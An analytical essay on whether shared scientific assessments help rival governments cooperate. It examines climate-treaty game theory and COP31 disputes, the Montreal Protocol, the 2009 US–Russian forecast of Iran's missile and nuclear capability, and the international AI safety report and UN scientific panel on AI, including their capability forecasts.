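
A more accurate assessment does not change the incentive here. Suppose governments know only that a country's own benefit from cutting emissions lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and scientists then establish that it is exactly 1. Cutting still costs the country 3. A selfish government would change its mind only if scientists found that the benefit was more than 3.

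A treaty helps a little. Suppose each of ten countries can cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If four countries agree to cut as long as all four do, each receives 4 and pays 3. Each has a reason to stay, because if one left, the other three would only break even and would stop cutting, and the leaver would lose its gain of 1. In a group of five, a country gains 2 by staying but 4 by leaving, because the other four would keep cutting. The treaty therefore stops growing at four members, and the ten countries together gain 28 out of a possible 70. Economists have found similarly small coalitions in many models of environmental treaties.

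### Disputes that science does not settle

Countries are unequal, and they have long disagreed about who should pay for past emissions. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United States insisted on a statement that the agreement's article on climate losses "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Governments later set up a fund for such losses, and 119 developing countries have asked it for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Governments have also promised to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they could not agree on which figure to triple and left a proposed target of $120 billion undecided.

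Climate damage and the costs of cutting emissions also fall unequally across countries. A few more tenths of a degree of warming threaten the existence of the Marshall Islands, while Saudi Arabia would lose its main export if fossil fuel use ended. At COP31 in Antalya, the last draft of the main political text acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

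Accounts conflict over who caused the failure at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking any language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and points out that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. Turkish officials told reporters that Saudi Arabia had agreed to mention fossil fuels using wording from earlier conferences, but that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Whichever account is right, the delegates were not arguing about how much the Earth is warming. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said afterwards that there was "no ambiguity in the science", according to allAfrica.

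Governments pay for emissions cuts now, while most of the benefits come decades later. If a government discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a benefit of $100 in fifty years is worth only $23 today. At 1 per cent, it is worth $61. Scientists can estimate the benefit, but they can't tell a government how much to care about people fifty years from now. Governments find it easier to promise cuts that are decades away. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, India promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2070. In the final hour of the conference, it objected to a call to "phase out" coal power, and delegates changed the text to "phase down".

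Domestic politics can decide even a single word of a climate agreement. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. The final draft of the 2015 Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. American lawyers noticed that "shall" would create a legal duty, which might have required the approval of a hostile Senate. The conference delayed its closing session to change the word to "should".

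A country that breaks a promise to cut emissions faces little punishment. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2011, with emissions far above that, it withdrew from the treaty before it had to buy credits for the difference. The Paris Agreement's rules require its compliance committee to be "non-punitive". The United States had pledged to cut its emissions by at least 61 per cent from their 2005 level by 2035. It had cut them by 17 per cent when the Trump administration abandoned the target, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

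### Experiments on dangerous thresholds

The ten-country example assumes that every cut does the same amount of good. If the climate has a tipping point, the last cut needed to avoid it does far more good than the others. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, showed that this can solve the free-rider problem when everyone knows where the tipping point is, because a country that skips its cut could trigger the catastrophe.

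In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could contribute up to twenty chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Each player also had €20 in a separate fund and lost much of it if the group contributed too few chips. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

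| What players knew | Chips needed | Loss to each player if the group fell short | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | Success |
| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | Success |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | Failure |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | Failure |

The group can reach a known threshold of 150 chips if each player gives fifteen, which costs each player €6. Anyone who holds back one of the expensive chips saves €1 but loses €15, because the group falls short. The same reasoning holds when the size of the loss is uncertain, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is much more than the chip costs.

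With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its giver €1 and returns €0.20 to them, but it is worth €2 to the whole group. The group should give all 200 chips, but each player does better by holding back, as in the ten-country problem. The groups mostly held back.

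The same payoffs show how precise the science would have to be. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, holding back an expensive chip raises the risk of disaster by 1/*w*. A group that has planned to be completely safe will hold together only if

15 / *w* + 0.05 > 1

which means that *w* must be less than about 16. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would have achieved nothing. In a second set of experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether cooperation changes sharply at such a dividing line, and found that it does.

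Climate scientists are unlikely to locate the threshold that precisely. Their range for climate sensitivity was no narrower in 2013 than in 1990, and Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold can never fall to near zero. Warnings of an uncertain threshold may still help. Groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

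Students playing once for a few euros are a rough model of governments that negotiate every year and can retaliate in other areas. The experiments are better evidence about the incentives than about how often real negotiations would fail. When the threshold was uncertain, players followed a familiar pattern, pledging less than they had proposed for the group and then giving less than they had pledged.

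### When not knowing helps

Uncertainty about who will suffer can instead make agreement easier. Suppose a treaty works only if all three countries join, and it will bring two of them a gain of 6 and the third a loss of 3. As long as nobody knows which country will lose, each expects an average gain of 3, and all three sign. If scientists identify the loser before the signing, that country refuses, and the three miss out on a combined net gain of 9.

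Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, made a more general version of this argument. Countries form coalitions more easily when they are similar, and they are more similar before they learn how climate change will affect each of them. Na and Shin concluded that governments should negotiate early and that better scientific information may do harm.

Later papers have qualified this result. *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita) extended the model from three countries to any number and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning the facts. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) proposed payments between members that would reduce the harm from learning or even turn it into a benefit. In the three-country example,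 if each winner pays the loser 2, all three still gain. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) found that uncertainty may lead more countries to join when pollution itself affects the chance of a sudden rise in damage.

These results are consistent with Barrett and Dannenberg's, because the countries in each case are uncertain about different things. A finding that shows where a shared danger lies can help rivals cooperate, but one that shows which of them will be hurt may make the others less willing to. If countries sign a climate treaty before they know who will lose by it, the losers may also leave once they find out, since such treaties are easy to leave.

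### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and three years later they agreed to stop using them. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

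The costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol were different from those of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been well over $1 trillion. These figures depend on the value placed on lives far in the future, but the costs were so small that the benefits would exceed them even if the estimates were far off. This is as if each country in the ten-country example gained more from its own cut than the 3 it cost.

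A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. They were well placed to sell the substitutes, and once they faced controls at home, they wanted the same controls on their foreign competitors. By contrast, almost every power station, car and steelworks emits carbon dioxide, and in 1987 nobody could sell a cheap replacement for coal.

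The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out, by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from them and, later, products containing CFCs. In the ten-country example, a country gains 2 by not cutting, so a trade penalty of more than 2 would make cutting the better choice. Such a penalty works best when most countries are already members. The EU now charges for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, but in Antalya many developing countries attacked this as a unilateral trade measure.

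Rivals and poorer countries received special terms. The Soviet Union could finish CFC factories already in its five-year plan. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, but joined soon after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund to cover the extra costs.

Scientific assessments influenced the Montreal Protocol on ozone more clearly than they influenced any climate agreement. In the mid-1980s, the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other bodies combined competing national studies into one assessment by about 150 scientists, which gave negotiators a common set of projections to argue about. But the negotiators signed the protocol before scientists had proved what caused the newly discovered Antarctic ozone hole.

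In early March 1988, DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The panel's finding could explain both the timing and the content of the change, though the company had also been working on substitutes.

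The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years, using new assessments. One panel, which includes engineers from industry, tells them which uses of a chemical already have a workable substitute. Governments therefore learned about the cost of the next step as well as the damage to the ozone layer, which helped them tighten the treaty repeatedly.

### Beijing in 2014 and Paris in 2015

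On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that it would get about 20 per cent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. The two countries produced about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. For years each had been able to cite the other's inaction as a reason to do little, and the announcement made that harder.

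The IPCC had just published its fifth assessment when the United States and China jointly announced emissions targets in November 2014, but the targets seem to owe more to domestic plans. Chinese leaders were under pressure over smog in their cities and wanted to rely less on coal. Obama chose a target he hoped to reach under existing laws, without a vote in Congress. The announcement is good evidence that rivals can coordinate on emissions, but it does little to show that an assessment persuaded them to.

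A year later, nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target and is expected to submit a stronger one every five years. The agreement avoids the four-member limit in the ten-country example by requiring much less of its members. A country can join by promising what it would have done anyway, although public comparison with other countries may push it to do somewhat more.

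Science had a clearer influence on the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Governments had aimed to keep warming below 2°C. From 2013 to 2015 they held a formal dialogue with IPCC scientists and other experts, who concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit and recommended aiming lower. This strengthened the case of small island states, which had campaigned for 1.5°C for years. The agreement accordingly calls for warming "well below" 2°C and for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

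### What has lowered projected warming

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, regularly estimate how much the Earth will warm by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's latest figures, and *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives Climate Action Tracker's.

| What governments do | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
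|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target, including all net-zero promises | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

Projected warming was higher in 2015, but estimates of how much higher vary. Greenpeace International gives a 2015 figure of 3 to 3.5°C, while Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* cites earlier warnings of up to 5°C. According to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*, Climate Action Tracker found that new commitments lowered projected warming by about one degree in the five years after the Paris Agreement, and that progress then stalled.

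Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in the improvement. Bill Hare, whose organisation helps run Climate Action Tracker, also says that the agreement helped to steer policy. Yamide Dagnet of the NRDC, by contrast, says that "economics, security and health concerns" have driven clean energy's progress. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), supports both views. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and there is also evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions.

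The two causes are hard to separate, because solar panels became cheap partly through government support. From 2000, Germany paid generously for solar electricity, and China subsidised the factories that made the panels. Climate science was one of Germany's reasons, but China also wanted an export industry.

Assessments have probably influenced long-term promises more than current policies. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. By the end of October 2020, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea had announced net-zero targets for 2050. Their target date matches the IPCC's too closely to be a coincidence. But most of the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table comes from promises that governments have yet to keep, and some may not keep theirs.

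Since 2021, the science has become firmer, but projected warming under current policies has hardly changed. UNEP's estimate of warming if countries fully meet their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in its 2025 report to 2.6°C a year later. Anne Olhoff, one of the scientists behind the report, attributed the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to corrected data on past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

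Emissions have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate, suggested that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would fall by 0.4 per cent that year. The reasons given were the growth of solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*.

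## The 2009 US–Russian forecast of Iran's missile and nuclear capability

In May 2009, a group of American and Russian experts published a forecast of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon and a missile to carry it. Iran's government could speed up this work, slow it down or stop it. This makes the forecast a closer precedent for a joint forecast of AI than studies of seismic waves or smoke are.

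The forecast arose from a dispute over missile defence. In December 2006 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, recommended putting ten interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles in flight) in Poland and a large radar in the Czech Republic. The US government said the system would protect Europe and the United States from Iran. US intelligence agencies had stated in 1999 and 2001 that Iran could develop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) by 2015, as Mistry recounts in *European Missile Defense*. Russian leaders did not believe that Iran could strike Europe, and concluded that the system was really meant to counter Russia's missiles.

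In 2007 the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, brought sixteen Americans and Russians together in Moscow to discuss Iran. According to the foreword of the institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, the group could not easily agree on what Iran intended, so they asked scientists to work out first what it could do. David Holloway led the American team and Leonid Ryabikhin the Russian one. The teams worked separately and in joint meetings for more than a year. Neither government commissioned the study, although some of the experts advised senior officials.

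### How to measure a rocket from a video

The experts relied on open sources, so neither side had to reveal secrets and outsiders could check the calculations. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who worked on the study, demonstrated this approach in a technical addendum, *A Technical Analysis of the Sejjil Ballistic Missile* (2009). Iran had tested the Sejjil, a two-stage missile, on 20 May, the day after the joint report came out.

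The missile left a bright white trail, which meant it burned solid fuel, since a liquid-fuelled missile like the Scud leaves almost no trail. Postol measured its height in successive frames of the launch video. The missile rose about 31 metres in two seconds, an acceleration of 1.6 times gravity. The engine also had to hold up the missile's weight, so its thrust was 2.6 times that weight. Postol estimated the weight at 21.5 tonnes, which makes the thrust about 56 tonnes.

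The speed that each stage adds follows from the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *g* × *I* × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub> / *m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *I* measures how efficiently the engine uses fuel (Postol assumed up to 250 seconds), and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the missile's mass before and after the stage burns. In Postol's figures, the first stage's burn reduces the mass from 21.5 to 9 tonnes and adds up to 2.1 kilometres per second. The second stage's burn reduces it from 6.8 to 1.9 tonnes and adds 3.2 kilometres per second. Gravity and air resistance reduce the 5.3 total by roughly 1 kilometre per second. The remaining speed is enough to carry a one-tonne warhead about 2,200 kilometres, the range Postol gave.

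For the nuclear programme, the experts looked for steps that Iran could not hide. By February 2009 Iran had about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, enough for one bomb if enriched further. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were monitoring the uranium, and Iran would have had to end that monitoring before enriching it further. The EastWest Institute stressed this visible step when it briefed members of the UN Security Council. The argument depended on Iran not enriching uranium secretly elsewhere. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a hidden enrichment plant near Qom.

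### The estimates and the disagreements

The table combines the figures in Postol's addendum with those reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Iran nuclear danger downplayed in reports*), Fox News (2015) and Defense Daily (*New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM*).

| Capability | Estimated time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | 1–3 years | a decision to build one |
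| Warhead small enough for a missile | about 5 more years | the first device |
| Missile that carries 1,000 kg for 2,000 km | 6–8 years | 2009 |
| Nuclear-armed missile of intermediate or intercontinental range | 10–15 years, without foreign help | 2009 |

The experts said it was unclear whether Iran had decided to build nuclear weapons. They counted the time in the first two estimates from whenever Iran made that decision, so they could agree on those estimates without settling the argument about Iran's intentions that had stalled the Moscow meeting.

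Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, praised the study but suspected the two teams of some compromise. In *Compromise in Threat Assessment* (2010), he wrote that they gave Iran's Shahab-3M missile a range of 1,100 kilometres with a one-tonne payload, while Russian specialists had calculated 1,500. The Russian figure is surprising because it made Iran look more dangerous when Moscow was playing down the threat. Dvorkin also thought that Iran might be able to build a warhead of only 500 kilograms, similar to designs found in Iraq. Each kilogram removed from the payload adds about a kilometre of range, so the missile could reach 2,000 kilometres with the lighter warhead. He knew of no evidence that Iran was working on one.

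The teams did agree that Iran posed no imminent long-range threat and that the planned defences could not be relied on to stop such a threat. Dvorkin reports that, in their best case, the ten interceptors would destroy no more than two Iranian missiles. The experts wrote, "It does not make sense, therefore, to proceed with deployment". A Czech group opposed to the radar reprinted the passage in nezakladnam.cz's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential* (2009).

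Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, rejected the report as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. Pentagon officials had answered similar criticism by pointing out that the interceptors were a variant of ones already deployed in Alaska and California, according to Satellite Today (2009). That deployment did not show that the variant would work against an Iranian attack.

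The Sejjil test exposed a more serious weakness. The teams had left solid-fuel missiles out of their analysis because they had too little data, yet they had also concluded that Iran lacked the scientists and factories to improve much on its old Scud technology. Postol argued that the test changed little. He estimated that a solid-fuel missile able to carry a nuclear warhead 5,000 kilometres would weigh at least 65 tonnes, too much to move easily. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert, answered in the Arms Control Association's *Showcase of Missile Proliferation* that Iran could simply double the Sejjil's first stage. The missile would then weigh about 35 tonnes and have a range of 3,700 kilometres, enough to reach the English Channel.

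Some of this gap comes from the different ranges they chose. Their main disagreement, which a launch video could not settle, was over how hard it is to make a bigger solid-fuel motor. Postol thought it would require major advances, while Rubin called it fairly straightforward.

### Did the report change the American plan?

On 17 September 2009 Barack Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech sites. The White House's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2009) gave two reasons. Intelligence agencies now believed that Iran's short- and medium-range missiles were developing faster than expected and its ICBM more slowly, and American interceptors had improved. The United States would start with smaller interceptors on ships around 2011 and extend the defence to all of Europe by about 2018.

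The joint report had an unusually direct route to the White House because James Jones, who had attended the 2007 meeting in Moscow, was Obama's national security adviser by early 2009. He received the main conclusions that February, as did Russia's foreign minister and the head of its Security Council, according to the institute's own account, *EWI's 2009 U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran* (2009).

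American estimates changed soon afterwards. In March the commander of US forces in Europe had told Congress that Iran might deploy an ICBM by 2015. In May a classified National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iran was unlikely to have one until between 2015 and 2020, according to Reuters. The previous estimate had been 2012 to 2015. Representative Michael Turner complained of a "sudden change", according to his office's *Opening Remarks at 2009 Multinational Ballistic Missile Defense Conference* (2009).

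The joint report therefore came early enough to have influenced the US intelligence estimate, but the agencies had their own reasons for changing it. An official quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *US official* said the estimate had changed because Iran was not carrying out the visible tests that a serious long-range programme would need. Another told Fox News, in *Intel Used by Obama Found Iran Long-Range Missile Capacity*, that the administration had ordered a "full scrub" of the intelligence for its review of missile defence. Independent analysts had also noticed the missing tests and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), had already raised doubts about the 1999 prediction. Government analysts could have reached the same conclusion as the joint team without reading its report.

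The new policy also matched the report only in part, because Obama dropped the two sites, as the experts had advised, but replaced them with a more extensive defence. Gates said the next day that the new defence would protect better than the old plan even if the forecasts about Iran proved wrong, according to Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Robert Gates Remarks on Missile Defense Plan* (2009). If he meant it, the decision did not depend on any forecast of an Iranian ICBM.

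Officials had practical reasons as well. Baker (2009) reports in *European Missile Plan Offers Better Defense, Gates Says* that the ship-based interceptors cost about $10 million each, compared with $70 million for the old ones, and could be in place six or seven years sooner. They would also cope better with many missiles fired at once. Obama also wanted better relations with Moscow, and had written to Russia's president about missile defence early in the year. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* that the agreements with Poland and the Czech Republic were still unratified when Bush left office.

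Neither the White House fact sheet nor Baker's account of the Pentagon briefing mentions the joint report. A memorandum from Jones's office or the text of the May estimate might show that the report changed someone's mind. Without such a document, the evidence shows only that its conclusions reached the right official before the decision. The report probably had even less effect in Moscow, which had doubted the Iranian threat from the start.

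### Why a common threat assessment did not save missile defence cooperation

The two presidents had meanwhile agreed to have their governments assess missile threats together. At a session in February 2010, a Russian delegate, Vladimir Yermakov, said that Iran lacked the industry to develop a missile that could carry one tonne for 3,000 kilometres. Rubin found the remark in American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. In a cable from October 2007, a Russian intelligence officer had said that Iran had no medium-range solid-fuel missiles and lacked the chemicals to develop them. The Sejjil had since proved him wrong, but Russia still did not think Iran could threaten Europe.

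At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, NATO and Russian leaders announced that they had agreed on a joint ballistic missile threat assessment. They also told officials to study how their missile defences might work together. The talks failed because the two sides disagreed about what Western interceptors could do to Russian missiles, a question that no study of Iran could settle. Russia wanted a jointly run system and a legally binding guarantee that the defences would not be used against its nuclear forces. NATO offered only to link two separate systems, and Washington refused to give the guarantee.

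Moscow worried most about the last phase of Obama's plan, due around 2020, which was meant to include an interceptor that could help against ICBMs. The United States cancelled that phase in 2013, but Russia still demanded the guarantee. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

The EastWest experts had anticipated this problem. They warned that the Czech radar could gather information on Russian ICBMs, that the interceptors in Poland might shoot down some of them, and that the United States could later add more interceptors. Even if both governments had agreed on every fact about Iran, Russia would have had no assurance about what the United States would build next.

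### How the forecasts turned out

The two estimates that counted from a decision remain untested, because the one to three years had not begun by March 2025, sixteen years after the forecast. American intelligence still judged then that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, according to The National's *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (2025).

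Readers can easily overlook that the forecast was conditional. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2009 that Iran was "at least six years away" from a deliverable weapon. A reader who remembered only that number could have called the forecast too pessimistic in 2016, although it had been neither confirmed nor refuted.

A conditional forecast like this one also needs regular updating, even if Iran never decides to build a weapon, because the time Iran would need can change. Iran kept enriching uranium, and by 2023 it was a nuclear threshold state, able to build a weapon quickly if it chose to, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes. It would have needed less time then than in 2009. Attacks can lengthen that time again. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and launched a larger attack with the United States in February 2026, according to the Council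 on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*.

The experts estimated that Iran would need six to eight years to develop a missile that could carry a tonne for 2,000 kilometres. Iran flew a missile with about that capability, the Sejjil, the day after they published. American intelligence reported in 2017 that Iran claimed to have deployed the Sejjil, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. 2017 Ballistic and Cruise Missile Threat* (2017). The experts' estimate was much too long for the first flight, but about right for deployment if Iran's claim was true.

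The experts did better on ICBMs. *Trump's Own Intelligence Shows His New War Is Baseless* (The Daily Beast, 2026) quotes a 2025 US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that Iran could have a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) report in *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by US intelligence, say sources* that this assessment had not changed in February 2026, when Donald Trump told Congress that Iranian missiles would "soon" reach the United States. The American predictions of an ICBM by 2015 were wrong. The joint forecast that Iran would need 10 to 15 years for a nuclear-armed long-range missile held up, but this is weak evidence of what Iran's rocket engineers could do, because Iran never built a warhead.

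Some of the report's critics expected faster progress. A paper from the Washington Institute suggested that Iran might begin testing a 3,900-kilometre missile within two or three years. A few years later, an analysis excerpted in The Iran Primer's *Long-Range Missiles a Decade Away* found that Iran had flown the Sejjil only once since 2009 and was having technical problems with it. This supports Postol's view that larger solid-fuel missiles would be hard to build. But Iran's leaders said they were limiting their missiles to 2,000 kilometres by choice, because their main enemies were within that distance. If they meant it, Iran's slow progress may have been due as much to a lack of interest in longer-range missiles as to a lack of skill.

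## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two small teams without a government mandate produced the US–Russian forecast of Iran's missiles. Governments have set up larger bodies with a broader task to assess AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is part of the United Nations. American and Chinese scientists have worked on both.

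### How the two bodies began

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Canada and France announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, but it became a looser partnership of governments and experts. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the idea in the *Financial Times*. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI could do and where it was heading.

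Governments met two weeks later at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit, where both the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The summit led to a plan for a shared scientific report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, followed by two short updates that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

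Each participating government nominates one expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Thirty countries nominated someone for the first edition, including the United States and China. Twenty-nine did so for the second, including China but not the United States, and Bengio and colleagues give no reason for the US absence. American researchers still helped write that edition, and two senior Chinese scientists from Tsinghua University advised the team. Nominating an expert commits a government to little, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

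The UN panel came out of the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with China in favour and the United States against.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members from the United States, two from China and one each from Russia and Iran. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

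Governments heard the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance. The next session is due in May 2027, and the panel's first comprehensive report should also appear in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, had already been through two editions. The UN panel has a better claim to be global because every member state had a vote on who would sit on it.

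### How fast AI may improve by 2030

Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for how AI could develop by 2030, which they took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
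| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on a computer, but learns new skills poorly | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks that take a person a month, under high-level direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, and sets and revises its own plans | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

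They consider all four plausible, give no probabilities and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The historical parallels don't help in choosing between them, because technologies have followed each path before. A government could therefore accept the whole table and still plan for whichever row suited its existing policy, as American strategists did when scientists could not say how large a war would have to be to cause a nuclear winter.

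Bengio and colleagues do report probabilities for some narrower questions. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, while people with a strong record in general forecasting gave 8 per cent.

Another forecast proved too cautious within months. Experts had given an even chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that the best score on FrontierMath had already reached 88 per cent, on a range of problems that extends beyond undergraduate level.

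The UN panel describes the future as a single sequence. In the short term, it expects larger models and early AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents and AI that can reason about cause and effect, and in the long term, "self-organizing and self-improving agents". It gives no dates or probabilities for these stages. It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles, but includes no scenario in which progress stops. Its forecast is more confident than the one in Bengio's other report, although the evidence in both is much the same.

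Both bodies rely on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need for it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best systems completed software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 per cent success, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months for the doubling time. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the task length after *t* months is

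*L* = 30 minutes × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the two ends of the UN panel's range lead to very different places.

| Doubling time | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 5 hours | 58 hours, or about 7 working days |
| 4 months | 32 hours, or 4 working days | about 2,050 hours, or a working year |

A system that can do a year's work on its own would have very different implications for a rival government than one that can do a week's work. Bengio and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the trend. The test tasks leave out much of the difficulty of real software work, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people, and many employers would need a success rate well above 80 per cent.

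The inputs to AI are just as hard to project. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They write in one place that it could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could reach about 3,000 times today's level if the trend continues. Fivefold growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures may have different starting dates. Readers will get very different impressions depending on which figure they see.

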